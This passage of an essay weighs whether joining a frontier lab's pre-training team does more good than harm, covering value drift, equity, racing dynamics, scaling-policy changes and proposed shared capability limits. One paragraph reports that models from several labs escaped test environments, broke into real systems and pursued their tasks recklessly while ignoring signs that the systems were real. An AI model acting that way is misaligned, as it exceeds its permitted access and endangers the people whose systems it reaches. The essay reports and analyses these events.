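All of this depends on people who join out of concern staying concerned, and Mowshowitz did not expect them to. He said he would not believe that someone still held the views they came in with after three years of stock options, enthusiastic colleagues and daily effort to improve the models. One 80,000 Hours adviser had noticed that people at labs tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and social conformity. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of views is unlikely because the leading labs are at least somewhat concerned about the risks.

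Coxon's example shows that a person can spend three years in pre-training without becoming complacent. One case cannot show how often drift happens, and neither can a survey of a lab's employees, because selection, value drift and sound argument can all produce the same level of agreement. Suppose that 100 people join and half of them fear a catastrophe. If 25 of the fearful leave, only a third of the remaining 75 are fearful, although nobody has changed their mind. If everyone stays but 17 people lose their fear, the proportion is again about a third, whether they lost it because their friends did not share it or because they saw good evidence that the lab's safety methods work. Hiring adds to the problem because, as 80,000 Hours warns, employees are people who already believe in the company's decisions.

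To tell these apart, someone would have to ask the same people for their views before they joined and again years later, including those who had left, and find out what changed their minds. Another of 80,000 Hours's advisers imagined a recruit who ends up thinking AI risk is overblown without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Anyone who writes down their views and reasons before joining can later check whether this has happened to them.

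Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about AI risk, had such a record when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He went to help design the character of its Claude models, which is not a capabilities role, but the pressures on his judgement are similar. He took several precautions:

- He published his reasons for going, and his doubts, before he started.
- He agreed with Anthropic that it would approve only what he wrote about his work there. He could write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke for himself.
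- He planned to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views about AI.
- He meant to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see his shares lose their value.
- He said that he would treat losing the ability to write publicly as a strong reason to leave, and that he would admit it and go if he came to think the job was a mistake.

He did not promise to keep his existing views, since his new colleagues might be right about some things. That is reasonable, but it means his precautions can only make drift easier to notice.

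### Equity

These companies pay staff partly in equity, which they typically earn over several years and lose if they leave early. 80,000 Hours says some people stay longer than they think they should because of it. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity two months before it would have vested.

A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that equity could bias his judgement, or make what was best for him differ from what was best for the world. But he did not want to turn the money down casually, because he might donate some of it and he valued the security and freedom it would give him and his family. He decided to accept it for the time being and reconsider as he learned more about his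 role.

Another Anthropic employee said that equity hardly affected their decisions, and that they did not notice it influencing them when they argued internally for something commercially costly. A reader objected that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee granted that outsiders could reasonably doubt the claim, but thought that colleagues, status and the pleasure of having inside information were much stronger pressures. That may be right, but it is a reason to guard against those pressures as well as equity, which is easier to remove.

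Some staff have pledged much of their equity to charity, and Anthropic matches part of such gifts. This reduces their personal gain, but the donation is worth more if the company does well, so employees who care about the charity still have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially. One person in the discussion saw an advantage in holding shares, because employees who call for caution can point out that they will lose money along with their colleagues. This argument works only inside the company, since outsiders struggle to tell what is in the company's interest.

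Refusing equity at the start would avoid most of the problem. Carlsmith kept the option of giving his up later, but by then it would have had time to influence him.

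## Whether a safety-minded lab at the frontier does more good than harm

Joseph's own defence of capabilities work rests on what Anthropic does with the models his team trains. It applies even to people who never move into safety or win over colleagues. Better models keep the company at the frontier, where its safety researchers can study the newest systems, rivals have a reason to copy its precautions, and governments have a reason to listen to it. If these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up AI, then in Joseph's view someone who improves its models is also doing good.

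Anthropic's chief executive still describes the company's purpose in much the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes for a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes and match its practices because good researchers want to work where those practices exist.

### Better models for safety research

Joseph told 80,000 Hours that safety and capabilities are "really intertwined". He cited a paper in which Anthropic's safety researchers reported a weakness in models' safeguards that they could only have found with models that accept very long inputs.

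The example supports a narrower claim than Joseph's. Longer inputs created the weakness, and finding it was useful because companies were going to sell models that accepted them anyway. The weakness also affected other companies' models, so researchers elsewhere might have found it without training a frontier model. Anthropic's interpretability research supports Joseph's claim better. The team started with tiny models, which anyone can build, but later identified recognisable concepts inside one of the company's commercial models. That required access to the model's inner workings, which companies do not normally give to outsiders.

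Wiblin said he had heard people question why labs should train Claude 4 when researchers are nowhere near learning everything they can from existing models like Claude 3. Joseph agreed that there was plenty left to do, but he thought researchers would aim their work better as AGI approached. They would aim it best in the last year before AGI, when they would also have the least time. In his view, labs should start early on work that has to be done in sequence, and also be ready to use that last year well.

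This is a good reason for safety researchers to have the newest models near the end, but a weaker reason for their own employer to build those models. Anthropic has since brought in outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, and given them "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). So people can study frontier models without working for the company that trains them, as long as it gives them access. Joseph could fairly answer that a less safety-minded company might not do so.

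He also pointed to two weeks early in the work on Claude 3 Opus when Anthropic's safety researchers helped his team. Several problems had come up at once, and he asked Ethan Perez, one of the safety leads, to take on a critical research project. Perez and most of his team started right away, during a staff offsite. Joseph concluded that they also thought it critical for Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

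They probably did think so, since they gave up two weeks of their own research. But they had already chosen to work at Anthropic, and a colleague in trouble was asking for help, so their willingness is little evidence that they were right. The episode also shows how easily safety staff can end up doing capabilities work, which Mowshowitz told applicants for safety roles to look out for.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in 2026 Anthropic transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mainly from pre-training and two other teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Someone who joins Joseph's team may therefore end up working on safety, at a time the company chooses.

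### The world without Anthropic

Joseph suggested judging Anthropic by imagining that it did not exist. He ran several different comparisons together, and they give different answers.

Joseph guessed that if everyone at Anthropic vanished, the other companies would not slow down or become much more cautious. But the field would have fewer people. Suppose that Anthropic employs a quarter of those doing frontier work, and that doubling the workforce makes progress about 41% faster, as in the earlier worked example. Losing Anthropic's staff would then slow progress by about 13% and delay AGI that was five years away by about nine months. The world would also lose Anthropic's safety research.

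If the company dissolved and its staff joined rivals, most of that delay would disappear, because just as many people would be building frontier models. The safety researchers would also be scattered, which Joseph thought would be a great loss because five people working together achieve far more than five who cannot talk to each other. But they would be at companies that may need them more.

An applicant's choice can make Anthropic's models slightly better or leave them slightly worse, but it can't make Anthropic disappear. Joseph recognised this, and said that a recruit should ask whether the world would be on a better course if Anthropic had better models. But Anthropic could do a lot of good by existing and still do less good the harder it pushes at the frontier. A possibility Joseph did not discuss, a lab that does its safety research from some way behind the frontier, shows how. The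 figures here are invented.

| Anthropic's position | Good done | Harm done | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six months behind the frontier | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| At the frontier | 100 | 60 | 40 |

With these numbers, the world is better off with Anthropic in either position, but people who help it catch up with the leaders do harm. If Anthropic could do only 30 units of good from six months behind, its net effect from that position would be 10 units, and the same people would be doing good. So the case for one more capabilities hire depends on how much of its good Anthropic could still do from behind.

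Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts this against him. He argues that by racing, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions, which he considers "woefully inadequate". He doesn't think the precautions justify the racing, especially if Anthropic could set an example from second place. However, a trailing lab would probably earn less and might struggle to pay for its research. Neither man estimates how quickly a lab loses influence as it falls behind the frontier.

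### Carlsmith's comparison

Before joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith imagined the world with and without the company, and felt worse about the one without it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do useful things such as showing the public how their newest models misbehave, setting industry norms and supporting good regulation. He thought Anthropic was more likely than other companies to do these things, and that this outweighed its contribution to the AI race.

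He was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He distrusted any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at great cost to its business. He noted that the comparison can mislead if it ignores what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he worried that the company was absorbing too much of the field's safety talent. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would play an important part in that.

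Carlsmith did not think his own decision depended on whether Anthropic does more good than harm, because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. This reasoning applies less well to capabilities jobs. He also wrote that, to a first approximation, anyone who joins an institution strengthens whatever it is already doing. Safety researchers can hope to be exceptions, but people in pre-training mostly cannot, because they produce the model. They therefore need to be more confident than Carlsmith did that Anthropic does more good than harm.

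### Competition between labs

Wiblin asked Joseph whether Anthropic, by competing, pushes other companies to release models sooner and test them less. Joseph said there was definitely an effect, but he did not know how large. He doubted that Anthropic added much to the heavy commercial pressure companies had already been under since the success of ChatGPT.

That was plausible in May 2024, but it is much harder to believe now. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on its index of AI capabilities, and days later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Joseph's team has kept the company at the frontier, and a company that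 large must put considerable pressure on its rivals from there. But the near tie suggests that the frontier would be about as advanced without Anthropic's best model, unless OpenAI was moving faster because Anthropic was close.

Joseph's answer also fits badly with the rest of his case, because if rivals pay enough attention to Anthropic to copy its safety practices, they presumably notice its new models too. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Those researchers could be wrong, but Joseph advised applicants to ask outside safety researchers what they think, and applicants who did so in 2026 would hear this view from some of them.

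Wiblin also suggested that it would be better for the labs to coordinate and buy more time. Joseph replied that you control only your own actions, and have to decide assuming the rest of the world will carry on more or less as before. Carlsmith largely agreed. He thought a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence yet, but he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some competitors would push ahead whatever it did.

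By September 2026, it was no longer clear that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, would press ahead whatever other labs did. Sam Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The same week, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described a public appeal from the company. OpenAI could easily say such things without acting on them. But when a rival says it will slow down if others do, Anthropic can no longer treat that rival's behaviour as fixed, because Anthropic is one of those others.

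### The scaling policies

The spread of scaling policies is the best early evidence that Anthropic's example influences other labs. METR had advocated such policies before Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Joseph hoped that companies with such policies would then need good safety techniques and would take them from Anthropic's published research.

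Three policies in about eight months fit his account, though METR's advocacy may partly explain why such policies spread. The timing also supports Mowshowitz's view, because Anthropic seems to have influenced its rivals before it led them. In late 2023, most testers rated OpenAI's GPT-4 above Anthropic's best model.

Amodei thinks much of this influence works through hiring. When candidates accept an offer because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, a recruit does a little good just by choosing Anthropic over a rival. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of what attracts people.

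Joseph valued the RSP because it put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. If a model reached the next level of danger, Anthropic could not earn money from it until the safeguards worked. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety requirements. Wiblin warned in his introduction to the interview that companies might one day just drop such policies.

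Anthropic kept the policy but dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Anthropic turned some requirements, including a demanding security standard, into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

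In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Other critics recalled employees assuring them that the policy bound the company.

Anthropic's reasoning follows naturally from Joseph's. If the company can do good only at the frontier, any precaution that would make it fall behind looks harmful, and the case for each precaution weakens as competition increases. This is strong evidence against taking a job based on a lab's promise to stop. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic will behave, because a company can hold a model back without having promised to.

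### Incidents and pauses

That summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got out of their test environments, and some broke into real computer systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases involving its Claude models. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

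Joseph had hoped that Anthropic would show other labs how to deploy powerful models responsibly. These cases count moderately against that hope, because Anthropic's models and testing failed in ways that its rivals' also did. Publishing an unflattering assessment sets a good example, but it does not show that being at the frontier made Anthropic's models safer.

OpenAI stopped training for safety reasons before Anthropic did. It paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and then the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It put off pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI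 Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic's delay supports Joseph's confidence in the company, because it gave up time in a close race when no rule required it to. But the delay also weakens the argument Anthropic made in February. Two companies had now paused without waiting for the others to agree, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly amid rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption. Still, pausing alone seems to do a company less harm than Anthropic feared, at least for a few weeks.

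Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. He still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### Proposals for shared limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a way for labs to slow down together. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. Labs would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable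 superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of what perplexity misses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

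A limit could still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast over time as the best models did. If the same is true of closed models, which he considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favour a limit despite its flaws. They worry about another kind of overhang, in which labs discover better training methods but don't use them until the limit lapses.

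Such limits would most directly affect the work of Joseph's team. While the cap held, someone who joined pre-training could do less to accelerate AI, though they might still add to the stock of methods not yet in use.

The exchange is moderately good evidence that frontier labs can influence each other on safety. Pachocki linked to Amodei's first essay on pacing when he explained why the industry needs shared measures, and Kaplan could reply with Anthropic's own figures only because Anthropic trains frontier models. A lab far behind would have had much less to offer. But OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left because they did not trust it to take safety seriously enough, set the example in this case by publishing its figures first.
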